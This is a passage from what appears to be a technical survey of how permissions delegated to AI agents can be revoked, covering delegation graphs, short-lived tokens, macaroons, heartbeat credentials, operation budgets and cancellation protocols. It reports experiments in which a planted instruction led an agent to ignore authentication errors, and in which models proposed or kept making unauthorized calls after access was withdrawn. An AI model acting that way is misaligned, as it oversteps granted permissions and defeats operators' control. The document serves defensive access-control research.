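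Revocation has to check the right to delegate separately from the access itself. Suppose P let R read invoices and share that access, Q let R read them but not share, and R gave Z access. Once P's grant is revoked, R can still read invoices but can no longer share that access, so Z should lose it. A search that only followed the grants would find a path from Q to R to Z and wrongly preserve Z's access.

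The weak global delete that Cramer and colleagues formalise handles this case. It removes every grant that the giver is no longer entitled to make and replaces it with the strongest weaker grant that the giver can still make. R can no longer make any such grant, so Z loses access. If R had given Z both access and the right to delegate, and R's surviving permission let it share only access, Z would still be able to read but not delegate. A reachability search can produce the same result if it continues past an agent only when the path to that agent includes the right to delegate the permission in question.

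Spending limits that get used up are harder still to handle. Zhou and Zhang point out that a valid credential does not show whether another agent has already spent the full amount allowed for a task. Suppose Y could pay up to $5,000 under P's grant and $2,000 under someone else's, and had paid $3,000 in bills before P's grant ended. Y could have between $0 and $2,000 left, depending on which grant covered those payments. To know how much is left, the company needs to record the spending under each grant as well as the grants themselves.

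### Who has to hold the graph

To apply the reachability rule, someone has to know every path that might survive. If one company runs all the agents, it can keep the whole graph and search it. This is harder when several companies run them, because each may have only part of the graph and may not want to show it to the others.

Liu and colleagues let a gateway check the answer without holding the full graph. The company announcing a revocation sends a signed bundle of evidence that divides all the agents into those that keep access and those that lose it. If the root revokes P, the gateway checks the bundle as follows:

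1. For Q, R and Z, which keep access, it checks a signed path from the root that doesn't use the revoked grant.
2. For P and Y, which lose access, it checks a signed list of every grant that each has accepted. P's only grant is the revoked one, and Y's only grant comes from P, which is also losing access.
3. It compares both groups with a signed list of all agents that had access before, to make sure that each agent appears exactly once.

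The lists in step 2 prevent a dishonest sender from cutting off R by leaving out Q's grant, because R's signed list would include it. The prototype rejected all 40 forgeries of this kind. For a graph of 2,000 agents, checking a bundle took just under half a second, nearly all of it spent on signatures. A gateway checks the bundle when a revocation arrives, so the agents' ordinary calls don't wait for it.

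This only partly solves the problem. The companies still have to agree on a complete list of agents and trust one another not to sign contradictory records. The bundles were also about two-thirds the size of the full graph, so a company would still reveal much about which agents work together. And the answer is exact only for the grants and revocations the gateway has seen, so if news of Q's withdrawal is late, R will appear to have a valid path.

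### Why a list of current permissions is not enough

Recording only which agents have access now might save a company effort, but *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proves that it discards information the next revocation may need. Suppose that in two companies, the root has granted a permission to P, and P has granted it to Y. In the second company, the root has also granted it to Y directly. Both companies would record only that P and Y have access. If the root then revokes P's permission, Y should lose access in the first company but keep it in the second.

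Recording who can reach whom through any number of steps doesn't help either. In both companies the root can reach P and Y, and P can reach Y, so the records are identical even though only one company has a direct grant from the root to Y. With five agents in a line below the root, there are ten possible shortcuts, which are grants that skip one or more agents. Adding any combination of them leaves the record unchanged, so 1,024 different sets of grants produce the same record. Yet for any two of these sets, some series of revocations will give different answers about who still has permission.

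The reachability rule withstands this objection because it works from direct grants, which take little space to store. Choi and colleagues show that one yes-or-no entry for each possible grant is enough under their rules. For 1,000 agents, that is a million bits, or 125,000 bytes, per permission. Limiting every agent to one parent would take less space, but then no agent could have a second path to fall back on.

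Designers must also decide whether the system keeps grants that no longer connect to a root. If it keeps P's grant to Y, Y can resume as soon as the root restores P. But an operator who thinks the system deleted that grant could accidentally restore Y when restoring P.

Choi and colleagues also tested whether language models can keep track of permissions themselves. Each test paired two cases with the same current permissions and the same upcoming revocation but opposite correct answers. GPT-5.6 got both answers right in 30 of 32 pairs when it had the full history, and in none when it had only a short summary of events. The summaries left out the fact that decided the answer, so they were identical for both cases in a pair, and a more capable model could not have done better.

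Smaller models also had trouble keeping their own notes. The open-weight models Qwen and Gemma read a series of grants and revocations in batches and updated a limited memory after each batch. Qwen then answered 57 of 96 pairs correctly, and Gemma answered 61. When the researchers gave them an exact record of the grants, which would have fitted in the same memory, their scores rose to 94 and 88. In one set of tests, Gemma's notes sometimes kept a grant but left out the earlier grant it depended on.

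An agent's own account of its permissions is therefore a poor basis for deciding what survives a revocation. In a further test, Choi and colleagues compared a system that carried out whatever Qwen proposed with one that checked each proposal against a trusted record of grants. Qwen's judgement was no better with the second system, and it proposed eight unauthorized actions under each. The first system carried out all eight, and the second blocked them all.

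## The case for permissions that lapse unless renewed

Even when an operator revokes a permission correctly, it can stay in use because the operator missed a copy or a gateway never received the revocation. Supporters of expiring permissions argue that both problems can be avoided if each permission stops working after a short time or a small number of operations unless someone renews it. To stop an agent, the operator stops renewing its permission. The operator doesn't have to find the copies, because each one has the same limit as the original.

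### Short lifetimes and leases

The simplest design is a token that contains its own expiry time. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) recommends that the tokens agents use to carry out tasks last only seconds to minutes, so that most permissions end by expiring. A token can't outlast the one it came from. If P's token expires at 10:05, the token that P makes for R must expire by then, and so must the one R makes for Z. If the root stops renewing P's token, the whole branch loses access by 10:05, as a full cascade intends, but no one has to send a revocation message. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes a similar limit on lifetimes. Both are individual drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force.

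A gateway can check one of Asor's tokens with little more than the root's public key and a clock. For longer-lived tokens, it can also consult a saved copy of a status list, and the token's expiry limits the harm if that copy is out of date.

Renewal has to pass down the chain too. Each token contains a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the exact token it came from. When P gets a new token, R's token still refers to P's old one and expires no later than that one does, so R needs a new token from P, and Z then needs a new one from R. A company with 1,000 agents on one-minute tokens would have to issue about 17 tokens a second, even when nothing went wrong.

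A lease is a permission that the issuer grants for a fixed term. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes giving each agent a small permanent set of permissions and leasing it anything more. Leases last 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. When a lease ends, the issuer withdraws the extra permission, whether or not the agent cooperates. Each minute that the agent holds extra permissions also uses up part of a limited budget. The agent can see the rate and save budget by returning permissions early. Parkinson and colleagues concede that a language model has no natural reason to save its budget and must be given one. They have not tested the design.

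Expiry also removes permissions that everyone has forgotten. The dormant agents that Arrakis found with working credentials would have lost their access within an hour under such leases. But this works only if someone decides whether each renewal is needed, because a program that renews every token on schedule will preserve a forgotten agent's access indefinitely.

### Macaroons and Biscuits

In some token formats, a holder can narrow a token's permissions and pass it on without contacting the issuer. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced the best-known of these formats. A macaroon carries a list of conditions, and any holder can add more but can't remove any.

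The method relies on HMAC, a function that combines a key and a message into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key, or work back from the code to the key. Suppose the invoice store has a secret key *K* and gives P a macaroon, and P wants to pass on a narrower one to R:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "macaroon 17")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "read only")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "before 10:05")
```

The store gives P the name "macaroon 17" and the code `s0`. P adds two conditions, the second of which is a time limit, computes `s1` and `s2`, and sends R the name, the conditions and `s2`. R can add a third condition by using `s2` as the next key. R would need `s1` to remove the time limit, but P kept that code. When R makes a request, the store recomputes the chain from *K*, compares the final code and checks every condition.

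Macaroons are quick enough to make that each can be set to expire after a few seconds. A macaroon can also include a condition that requires fresh proof from another service, such as one that tracks revocations. R's macaroon then stops working if the service stops providing that proof.

A gateway must know *K* to check a macaroon, and Asor objects that such a gateway could also issue new ones. Biscuits, a later format, use public-key signatures instead, so a gateway can check them without being able to create them. A holder narrows what a Biscuit permits by adding a block of restrictions, and each block has its own revocation identifier.

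The OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for signing in to online services, published *Identity Management for Agentic AI* in 2025. The paper calls revocation in these systems "largely unsolved". P can make R's token without telling the issuer, and R can use it at a gateway that never contacts the issuer. If the user then withdraws P's access, the token format provides no way to notify the gateway.

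As with Pidlisnyi's signed records, a gateway that has received notice that P's block is revoked can refuse every Biscuit built on it. But the notice may not reach every gateway in time. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes several standards for sending such notices between companies, but doesn't treat timely delivery as guaranteed. It therefore suggests limiting each credential to a fixed number of operations, so that a revoked credential can do only limited harm before the notice arrives.

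### How heartbeat credentials work

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes a design that needs no revocation notice. R's credential can last a day, but R can use it only with a recent signed message from P, called a heartbeat. When P shuts down, the heartbeats stop and R's credential soon becomes useless.

In the invoice example, the design works as follows:

1. P has a secret from which it derives a private key for each child, using the child's name as an input. P gives R its private key and a credential. P also has a separate pair of keys for heartbeats, and R's credential contains a hash of P's public heartbeat key and R's name. The hash ties R to P's heartbeats.
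2. The system divides time into numbered intervals, for example of 10 seconds. In each interval, P hashes its public heartbeat key together with the interval's number, signs the result with its private heartbeat key and sends it to its children.
3. When R calls a tool, the gateway sends it a random number. R signs that number together with the latest heartbeat. The number is different each time, so nobody can reuse an old answer.
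4. The gateway uses its own clock to check that the heartbeat is recent. It then checks that P signed the heartbeat, that R's credential belongs with P's heartbeat key, and that R signed the random number. If any check fails, it refuses the call.

The gateway needs a stored copy of P's public heartbeat key for step 4, but it doesn't need a network connection to P or any central server. The design assumes each agent has one parent, so R would need separate credentials from P and Q.

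### How long an agent can outlast its parent

Let *h* be the heartbeat interval and *W* the freshness window, which is the maximum heartbeat age the gateway accepts. Deochake recommends *h* = 10 seconds and uses *W* = 30 seconds, so a heartbeat can be up to three intervals old and still be accepted.

Suppose P sends a heartbeat at the start of interval 0 and the operator shuts it down an instant later. The gateway accepts that heartbeat in intervals 0, 1, 2 and 3. It first refuses R at the start of interval 4, which is 40 seconds after the shutdown. If the operator shuts P down at the very end of interval 0, R has only 30 seconds left. If the gateway's clock is slow by up to ε seconds, R gains up to ε more. In the worst case, then:

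exposure window ≤ *W* + *h* + ε

With a clock error of one second, the limit is 41 seconds. In Deochake's tests, the longest window with the recommended settings was 39.2 seconds. With a two-second interval, the longest window was 7.8 seconds, and the limit was 8 seconds. A clock that ran 30 seconds slow stretched the window to 70 seconds. A fast clock shortens the window and can block agents that are still entitled to work.

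The window starts only when P stops sending heartbeats, so it doesn't include the time the operator takes to notice a problem. A hijacked P will keep its children working until someone stops it. If an attacker has copied P's heartbeat key, shutting P down isn't enough, because the attacker can sign new heartbeats. The operator must then get the gateways to stop trusting that key, which again depends on a message reaching them. Deochake assumes that the key is kept in protected hardware so that an attacker can't copy it.

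### Tests with agents

Deochake built a four-level hierarchy of 49 agents, with one root, three coordinators, 15 workers and 30 sub-workers. After the root stopped, all 48 others lost access within the test's 20-second limit. The slowest coordinator and slowest worker each took 16.0 seconds, and the slowest sub-worker took 15.4.

The published checking procedure doesn't fully explain this result, because it checks only the heartbeat of an agent's direct parent. If the operator stopped P, a gateway following the procedure would still accept Z for as long as R kept sending heartbeats. The sub-workers in the test lost access as quickly as the coordinators, so either the gateways checked every heartbeat on the chain or the test also stopped the agents in between. Deochake also says that the number of signatures to check grows with the depth of the chain, which suggests the first explanation.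 Anyone who builds this system should have the gateways check every heartbeat on the chain.

The procedure has another gap when P wants to cut off only one child. Deochake suggests that P stop sending heartbeats to that child. But P signs the same heartbeat for all its children, so if P stopped sending it to Y, Y could use a copy from R. P could prevent this by signing a separate heartbeat for each child, though that would take more work.

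Other tests used agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Five workers kept calling tools after their coordinator shut down. With ordinary one-hour OAuth tokens, they made 175 calls in the 44.7 seconds that Deochake recorded. With heartbeat credentials, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and then none. The workers made about four calls a second in both cases, so the heartbeats reduced the total by stopping them sooner rather than by slowing them down. At that rate, the OAuth workers could have made about 14,000 calls before their tokens expired.

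In another test, a planted instruction told a worker to ignore authentication errors and carry on. Safety rules inside the agent's software failed to stop it, and it made 20 calls after its permission should have ended. With heartbeat credentials, the worker still tried to continue, but the gateway refused all ten attempts. Persuading the model doesn't get a call past the gateway, because the model can't produce P's signature.

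The checks added little delay. Five typical tasks took 19.70 seconds with heartbeats and 19.56 without, an increase of 0.71%. In a faster version of the software, creating a heartbeat, proving possession of it and checking the proof took 0.26 milliseconds in total.

Deochake also reports that heartbeats shorten the exposure window 90-fold compared with OAuth. That figure is a token lifetime of 3,600 seconds divided by a heartbeat window of 40 seconds. The improvement would be 7.5-fold over five-minute tokens, and there would be none over 40-second tokens. The comparison also assumes that OAuth gateways never ask the server whether a token is still valid. A similar figure for stolen credentials, 295-fold, doesn't match the reported measurements, since 3,600 seconds divided by 13.2 seconds is about 273.

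Renewing permissions by heartbeat requires fewer signatures than using very short tokens. For 1,000 children, 40-second tokens would require 25 new signatures a second. P signs one heartbeat every ten seconds, no matter how many children it has, though it still has to deliver a copy to each.

### Permissions limited to a number of operations

Under the same time limit, a fast agent has more chances to do harm than a slow one. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, compares this with a problem in computer chips. Each processor keeps copies of memory values in a small, fast store called a cache. When one processor changes a value, the copies held by the others go out of date. An agent's token is likewise a copy of a decision that the issuer may since have reversed.

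Chip designers handle outdated copies of data in several ways, and Parakhin describes an equivalent of each for permissions. The issuer can notify agents of a revocation immediately, agents can check at intervals, or permissions can expire after a set time. The fourth method resembles chips that refresh their copies at fixed points in a program. Each permission covers *n* operations, after which the agent must renew it.

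An agent that performs *v* operations per unit of time can perform at most *v* × *L* unauthorized operations before a permission with lifetime *L* expires. If the permission instead has a budget of *n* operations, and the agent has used *k* of them when the issuer revokes it, the agent can perform only the remaining *n* − *k*, which is never more than *n*, regardless of its speed. It then has to ask for a renewal, which the issuer refuses.

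Parakhin simulated an agent that performed 100 operations per tick, the simulation's unit of time, and whose permission ended at the start of the run:

| Method | Limit | Calculation | Unauthorized operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lease | Speed × lifetime | 100 × 60 | 6,000 |
| Checks on use, at intervals | Speed × (network delay + check interval) | 100 × (1 + 23) | 2,400 |
| Immediate notice | Speed × network delay | 100 × 5 | 500 |
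| Budget | Number of operations allowed | 50 | 50 |

All four results follow from the settings. The agent's speed never varied, so the ten runs with each method gave identical results. The network delay also differs between rows, at one tick for periodic checks and five for immediate notice. With a five-tick delay, the periodic checks would have allowed 2,800 operations.

The budget allowed 1/120 as many unauthorized operations as the lease but required 120 times as many renewals. At 100 operations per tick, a budget of 50 lasts half a tick, while a lease lasts 60 ticks. A lease of half a tick would also have limited the agent to 50 operations. Parakhin puts the overhead of renewal at 2% with a budget of 50 and 10% with a budget of 10, if each renewal takes one tick.

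A budget is more useful than a lease when an agent's speed changes. Suppose an agent normally performs one operation per tick, and an attacker speeds it up to 100 per tick. A 60-tick lease that would have allowed 60 unauthorized operations now allows 6,000, while a budget of 50 operations still allows 50. An agent with little to do also renews less often under a budget than under a lease.

In a simulated bank with ten slower agents, budgets allowed an average of 32.3 unauthorized operations, slightly more than the 29.9 under leases. Each agent had a 50% chance of acting in each tick, so a budget of 60 operations on one permission would last about 120 ticks, the same as the leases. The revocation also came at tick 100, when the leases had only 20 ticks left. In a third scenario, leases allowed 184 times as many operations as budgets, but the leases lasted 3,000 ticks and the simulation ran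 for only 300, so no lease could expire.

The limit of *n* applies to each permission separately, so if P gave 1,000 helpers a budget of 50 each, they could perform 50,000 operations after the root withdrew P's permission. If the helpers instead shared P's own budget, the total would stay at 50, but either P would have to divide it in advance or the helpers would all need a common counter.

A gateway also has to do the counting. In Parakhin's simulation, the agent's own counter triggers renewal, but a hijacked agent could ignore that counter. If several gateways accept the same permission, they need to share the count, or the agent could use its full budget at each one.

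Even a correct count of operations does not measure harm. Reading fifty invoices may do little harm, while a single payment could empty an account, and Parakhin acknowledges that an attacker could choose the most damaging operations. A budget also has no time limit, so an idle agent could keep its last few operations for years. An expiry time is therefore a sensible addition. Together, the two limits allow the agent *n* or *v* × *L* operations, whichever is smaller.

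### The price of constant renewal

A gateway that checks heartbeats on its own can't distinguish a lost connection from a revocation, because P's heartbeats stop arriving in both cases. With the recommended settings, a network failure stops all of P's children within about 40 seconds, even though nobody distrusts them. Deochake calls this unacceptable for critical work, but argues that refusing access is the right default when an agent could cause irreversible harm.

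Losing a few messages is easier to tolerate. In a simulation of 100 agents in which 10% of heartbeats went missing, gateways wrongly refused 0.15% of requests. Giving the agents three heartbeats in advance reduced this to 0.01%. However, R could use the spare heartbeats to keep working for up to 70 seconds after P shut down, when it should have stopped. The simulation also treated each loss as independent, whereas a real network failure would usually block all of P's heartbeats at once.

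No gateway that relies only on the age of the last renewal can avoid this trade-off. For R to keep working through a five-minute network failure, the gateway must accept a heartbeat that is five minutes old. But R's latest heartbeat looks the same if P has been shut down, so R can keep working for at least five minutes after the shutdown. At the four calls a second seen in Deochake's test, that would be 1,200 calls.

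Budgets make fast agents especially sensitive to failures. The simulated agent with a budget of 50 operations would stop within half a tick of losing its connection to the issuer, while an idle agent might be unaffected by an outage.

Whoever renews permissions becomes a point of failure. This is the authorization server for short-lived tokens and every agent with children for heartbeats. With heartbeats, R and Y stop even if P merely crashes. An attacker who can overload the authorization server or cut P off from its children can stop agents without stealing any key. A company can reduce this risk with backup servers and several delivery routes, but it has to keep them all running to protect against an event that may be rare.

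Expiry also stops only what depends on the expiring permission. Zhu and Wang point out that an agent may already have used its token to create another credential or to start a job that never checks the token again.

### Whether a missed heartbeat suspends or revokes

A permission that nobody renewed may be suspended or revoked. Which it is becomes clear when the renewing agent or server comes back:

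| Design | What happens when renewal becomes possible again |
|---|---|
| Short-lived token | The old token stays expired, and the issuer can provide a new one if the underlying grant still exists |
| Lease | The agent must request the extra permission again, and repeated requests cost more |
| Macaroon that needs outside proof | The same macaroon works again with a new proof, unless it has expired |
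| Heartbeat credential | The same credential works again with the next heartbeat, unless it has expired |
| Budget of operations | The issuer renews the budget unless it has recorded a revocation |

Deochake describes an agent whose heartbeats have stopped as "terminated", but the agent becomes active again as soon as it receives a new heartbeat from its parent, so it has in effect been suspended. This means the company does not have to issue new credentials after a network failure. However, this kind of reactivation is dangerous after an attack, because restarting P with its old heartbeat key also restores R and Y, along with any helper the attacker created through P.

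The operator can turn the suspension into a revocation by giving P a new heartbeat key. The children's credentials refer to the old key, so P has to issue new ones to the children that should return. Waiting for the old credentials to expire also works, but Deochake suggests that credentials last 24 hours, and an operator will often want P back sooner.

The issuer can't tell from a missed renewal why it was missed, so the reason has to be recorded elsewhere. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends combining short-lived permissions with a lasting identity record for each agent. If that record lists R as active, the issuer can renew R's permission automatically after an outage. If it lists R as suspended or retired, the issuer should refuse, even when the network is working and P asks it to restore the permission.

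## Whether withdrawal stops work already under way

Full cascades, suspension, precise revocation and expiry all work only if a withdrawn permission stops having effects. But a gateway that has not been notified of the withdrawal may keep accepting calls, and a tool that has already accepted work, such as a payment waiting in a bank's queue, may finish it without checking the permission again.

### Six stages of a revocation

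Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, study notices that reach a company's systems but not all of its gateways. In their setup, a sending service delivers each revocation notice to receivers, and each receiver passes it on to a group of gateways. They divide the process into six stages:

| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0, committed | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
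| C1, queued | The sending service has saved a signed notice for delivery |
| C2, acknowledged | The receiver has confirmed that the notice arrived |
| C3, persisted | The receiver has verified the notice and saved it |
| C4, enforced | Every gateway concerned has saved an instruction to refuse the agent's calls and has confirmed this |
| C5, effect prevented | No forbidden effect took place during a set observation period |

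An effect here means a lasting change, such as a new file or database row. The revocation is complete only if

C0 and, for every gateway *g*, C4(*g*) and C5(*g*)

This condition omits C1 to C3 because they show only that the notice is on its way. Yet many systems report success at an early stage. When an OAuth server confirms that it has revoked a token, for example, it has reached only C0.

The OpenID Foundation (2025) has approved standards for sending security notices between services. The Shared Signals Framework covers delivery, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines particular notices, including one for a revoked session. According to *OpenID CAEP 1.0*, receivers can use these notices to reduce the access of "human or robotic users". The sender can push each notice to the receiver, or the receiver can poll for new ones, according to slides from FOSDEM, an open-source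 software conference. Both methods include an acknowledgement, which corresponds to C2.

An observer who sees only C0 to C3 can't tell whether a revocation worked. Suppose that in two runs the issuer records the same revocation, the sender queues the notice, and the receiver acknowledges and saves it. In the first run, every gateway then gets the notice and refuses the agent. In the second, the link between the receiver and one gateway is broken, and that gateway lets a call through. The records up to C3 are identical, so any rule based on them must classify both runs the same way. Classifying both as complete would be wrong about the second run, and a rule that classifies both as incomplete could never confirm a success.

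Liu, Yu and Zhang note that stronger assumptions would remove this problem. With heartbeat credentials, for instance, a broken link leads to refusals instead of forbidden effects.

### Experiments with a broken link

To test this gap, Liu, Yu and Zhang built a system of 16 hosts on Amazon's cloud. Eight were gateways, four under receiver A and four under receiver B. The others included Keycloak, an open-source sign-in server that sent the notices, and two services where calls could create real files and database rows. The researchers replayed 225 calls after each revocation, 113 through A's gateways and 112 through B's.

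They then added a firewall rule that blocked only the traffic from receiver B to its gateways. B could still receive notices, and its gateways could still receive calls.

| Condition | Did B acknowledge and save the notice? | Confirmations from B's four gateways | Calls that took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal delivery | Yes | 4 | 0 of 225 |
| Link from B to its gateways blocked | Yes | 0 | 112 of 225 |
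| Link restored | Yes | 4 | 0 of 225 |

In all three conditions, both receivers confirmed delivery to the sender. With the link blocked, every call assigned to B's gateways (49.78% of the total) took effect. The researchers repeated the sequence 30 times, then built a separate set of 16 hosts and repeated it another 30 times. The counts were the same every time.

The percentage follows from how the researchers assigned the calls. If B had served one gateway instead of four, about an eighth of the calls would have taken effect. The researchers warn against reading the percentage as an incident rate. The experiment tested what happens when this link fails and did not measure how often it fails in practice.

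Adding a second delivery method doesn't automatically repair the fault. In a related test, a receiver polled for its notice and passed it on, and its gateway then refused all 225 calls. But polling can't recover a pushed notice that the receiver has already acknowledged, because the sender no longer lists that notice as pending. Liu, Yu and Zhang suggest several remedies, including keeping each notice pending until the gateways confirm that they have enforced it.

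### A test with a live agent

Replayed calls don't react to a refusal, so the researchers also tested an agent that chose its own next step. It ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and worked on ten file and database tasks from MCPMark, a benchmark for agents that use tools. The system revoked the agent's permission after its first tool call finished but before the agent saw the result.

| | Normal delivery | Faulty delivery |
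|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20 | 20 |
| Runs with further calls | 17 | 18 |
| Further calls | 31, all refused | 344, all allowed |
| Effects | 0 | 145 |

The 145 effects came from 16 of the 20 runs with faulty delivery. The difference in the number of calls partly reflects the agent's behaviour, because an agent may soon give up if its calls are refused but carries on if they succeed. The agent completed only four tasks correctly across all 60 runs, including the 20 without any revocation. The test shows that an ordinary agent will use a permission that a gateway has failed to withdraw, but the count of 145 is weak evidence of how much a more capable agent would do.

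Confirmations from every gateway are better evidence than confirmations from receivers, but they aren't enough to show that a revocation is complete. Liu, Yu and Zhang wrote a monitoring program and checked it on eight scenarios, only one of which was a completed revocation. A rule that stopped at C3 wrongly classified the other seven as complete. A rule that stopped at C4 misclassified five, including three in which a forbidden effect had occurred. Their monitor, which also requires evidence about effects, made no mistakes. They designed the scenarios themselves, so this is a check of the program's logic rather than an independent test.

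The monitor covers only the gateways, calls and period listed in advance. If Y's permission also works at an unlisted gateway, the monitor can report completion while Y keeps paying bills there.

### Two hypotheses that failed

The researchers also reported two ideas that didn't meet the targets they had set beforehand. One was that combining direct notices with a separate repair route would stop old permissions quickly at an acceptable cost. They simulated 1,000 gateways and blocked the notices to some of them:

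| Notices blocked | Method | Calls allowed per gateway after revocation | Messages per gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Notices with repair | 0.877 | 8.001 |
| 20% | Polling a log | 50.549 | 6.001 |
| 50% | Notices with repair | 1.663 | 9.501 |
| 50% | Polling a log | 50.549 | 6.001 |

Their limit was 8.1 messages per gateway, which the combined method stayed within when 20% of notices were blocked but exceeded at 50%. They chose that limit themselves, though, and many companies would accept 3.5 extra messages per gateway to cut unauthorized calls from about 51 to fewer than two.

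The other idea was that scheduling by risk would reduce harm by at least 30% compared with treating everything alike. On 204 recorded MCPMark runs, this scheduling did slightly worse on both chosen measures, though the differences were uncertain. Liu, Yu and Zhang kept the original targets and dropped the claim.

### What a cancel request achieves

Even if every gateway refuses new calls, tools may still be working on earlier ones. The operator can send a cancellation request, but the common protocols don't guarantee that the work will stop.

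For ordinary requests, Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) recommends that a server receiving a cancellation message stop processing and free the resources it was using. The server may ignore the message if the work has finished or can't be cancelled. The work may also finish before the message arrives. In the protocol's Ruby software development kit, cancelling doesn't forcibly stop a tool's code, so a long-running tool has to check for cancellation itself.

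*Tasks Extension* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026) describes an extension to the Model Context Protocol for longer jobs, such as heavy computations and batch processing. The server returns a task number, which the client uses to check progress. If the client asks to cancel the task, the server must acknowledge the request but "is not obligated to actually stop the work", and the task may still end as "completed". The client is allowed to delete its own record of the task as soon as it sends the request, in which case it may never learn whether the work stopped.

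Suppose Y has asked a bank's server to pay 40 bills as one task, and the operator cancels the task after the tenth payment. The protocol allows the server to acknowledge the cancellation and still pay the other 30 bills, even though Y's software has already discarded the task number, which the protocol also allows.

Similarly, when a caller asks to cancel a task in Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for passing work between agents, the server will try but may not succeed, according to the documentation for one A2A client (pub.dev, *cancelTask method*). If the agent supports cancellation, the caller should expect no more updates on the task (Google Cloud, *Method*), but a lack of updates doesn't show that the work has stopped. A2A treats the other agent as opaque, so the caller sees the task's state but not the agent's tools, memory or plans (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*).

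These rules are reasonable for ordinary use, because a server can't guarantee that it will stop a payment it has already sent to another bank. But a cancellation message doesn't prove that the work has ended.

The frameworks that run agents have similar gaps. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six of them with short scripted workflows and no language model, so any failure had to come from the framework. In all six, at least one kind of tool could still take effect after the framework reported that the run was cancelled. The usual cause was a tool running on a separate thread that the framework couldn't interrupt. *Airlock* (2026) describes later releases of two of these frameworks and reports that OpenAI's still doesn't stop synchronous tools, which must finish before returning control, and that CrewAI has no cancel command.

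### Work that outlives its permission

Zhu and Wang show how the operator can be wrong about a shutdown even when every report is true. They consider a worker agent that two separate roots have authorized. Suppose the roots are a company's finance and legal departments. While working for finance, the worker puts a payment message in a queue and reserves the money at a bank. Finance then decides to withdraw its permission. The operator receives three pieces of good news:

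- The task's server has confirmed the cancellation.
- The issuer has revoked the token that started the work.
- The program that started the work has exited.

But the message is still in the queue. A worker can pick it up an hour later and turn the reservation into a payment.

Shutting down the worker and everything below it would be the wrong remedy, because it would stop the legal department's work, which is still permitted, and might not remove the queued message. Leaving the worker alone would also be wrong, because finance's payment could then go through under legal's permission.

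Zhu and Wang call something a carrier if it can preserve or use a permission after the agent that created it has stopped. Carriers include queued messages, reservations, scheduled jobs, automatic retries, and tokens that the agent obtained with its original token. To withdraw a root's permission safely, their protocol has to find every carrier that relies on it.

### The cut at the root and the barriers at providers

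Each root has a version number, and every grant records the number that was current when the root made it. To withdraw finance's permission, the protocol starts with a cut, in which the system permanently retires the current number, say 7, and moves on to 8. Nobody can then create or extend a grant under 7. The cut also fixes the lists of providers to check and messages already in transit.

The cut doesn't stop work that already has a grant. To stop that work, each provider that carries out effects, such as the bank, must install a barrier. After the bank learns of the cut, it records the barrier in the same log as its accepted payments and refuses any payment under number 7 that comes later in that log.

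| Time | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The root retires number 7 | No new grants under number 7 |
| 10:00:03 | The bank accepts a payment under number 7 | The payment stands, and the bank must account for it |
| 10:00:05 | The bank installs its barrier | |
| 10:00:06 | Another payment arrives under number 7 | The bank refuses it |

The times are only for illustration. Only the order of entries in the bank's own log matters, so the bank's clock doesn't have to agree with the root's. The bank issues a signed receipt for each payment it accepted before the barrier that was either still open at the cut or came in after the cut. The receipts tell the company exactly which payments got through.

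Every provider then looks for remaining carriers. Each one must have ended, lost its ability to cause effects, committed its effect before the barrier, or moved to another valid permission. If the provider can't establish which applies, it marks the carrier as unknown.

### Messages between two empty queues

Checking each provider separately can miss a message. Suppose provider 1 reports that it has nothing left to send, and then sends a message to provider 2. Just before the message arrives, provider 2 reports that it has nothing waiting. Both reports were true when made, but the message can still have an effect.

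Zhu and Wang therefore give every message between providers a unique number. The sender records each message once, and the receiver later records whether it accepted the message, its barrier rejected the message, or the message expired. The system then checks that every message on the list fixed at the cut has exactly one outcome. It compares message numbers instead of counting messages, because a missing message and a duplicate of another would cancel out in a count. If the receiver accepted a message, the resulting work also goes on the receiver's list of carriers.

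The protocol gives one of three verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quiescent | The retired permission can't cause any new effect at the listed providers | Every barrier is in place and every message has an outcome |
| Not quiescent | The system knows of something that can still act or has acted too late | A finance payment is still in the queue |
| Indeterminate | The system lacks the evidence to decide | The bank doesn't answer |

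If the system finds a payment in the queue and can't reach another provider, the verdict is "not quiescent", because the queued payment shows that work is still pending, whatever the other provider would report. Waiting doesn't change an "indeterminate" verdict to "quiescent". An operator may decide to stop waiting, but the record will still show that nobody confirmed the shutdown.

### Seventeen test cases

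Zhu and Wang registered 17 test cases with their expected outcomes, and the software matched all 17. Seven tested whether the system accepted a late effect. In the main comparison, a separate worker program had scheduled its effect before anyone intervened. The worker acknowledged the cancellation but still attempted the effect.

| What the controller did | Cases | Late effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the work | 2 | Accepted in both |
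| Cancelled the work and made the cut | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancelled the work, made the cut and installed the barrier | 2 | Refused in both |
| Made the cut and installed the barrier, then restarted the system | 1 | Refused |
| Made the cut and installed the barrier, then faced a program that had loaded the old records | 1 | Refused |

The work and the order of events in the main comparison were otherwise the same, so the barrier accounts for the difference. An operator who retired the permission at the root and got confirmation of the cancellation would still have let the effect through.

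The other ten cases tested the bookkeeping. In one, the system moved work from one root to another and let it continue. In two, evidence was missing, and the verdict was correctly "indeterminate". A separate checking program reached the same result in all 17 cases and rejected 44 records that the researchers had altered to hide a violation.

The tests used no outside provider, and their effects were harmless entries in a local file. They show that the software follows its own rules and that the barrier is necessary, but not that banks or cloud services could or would install such barriers.

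### Opaque providers and permanent effects

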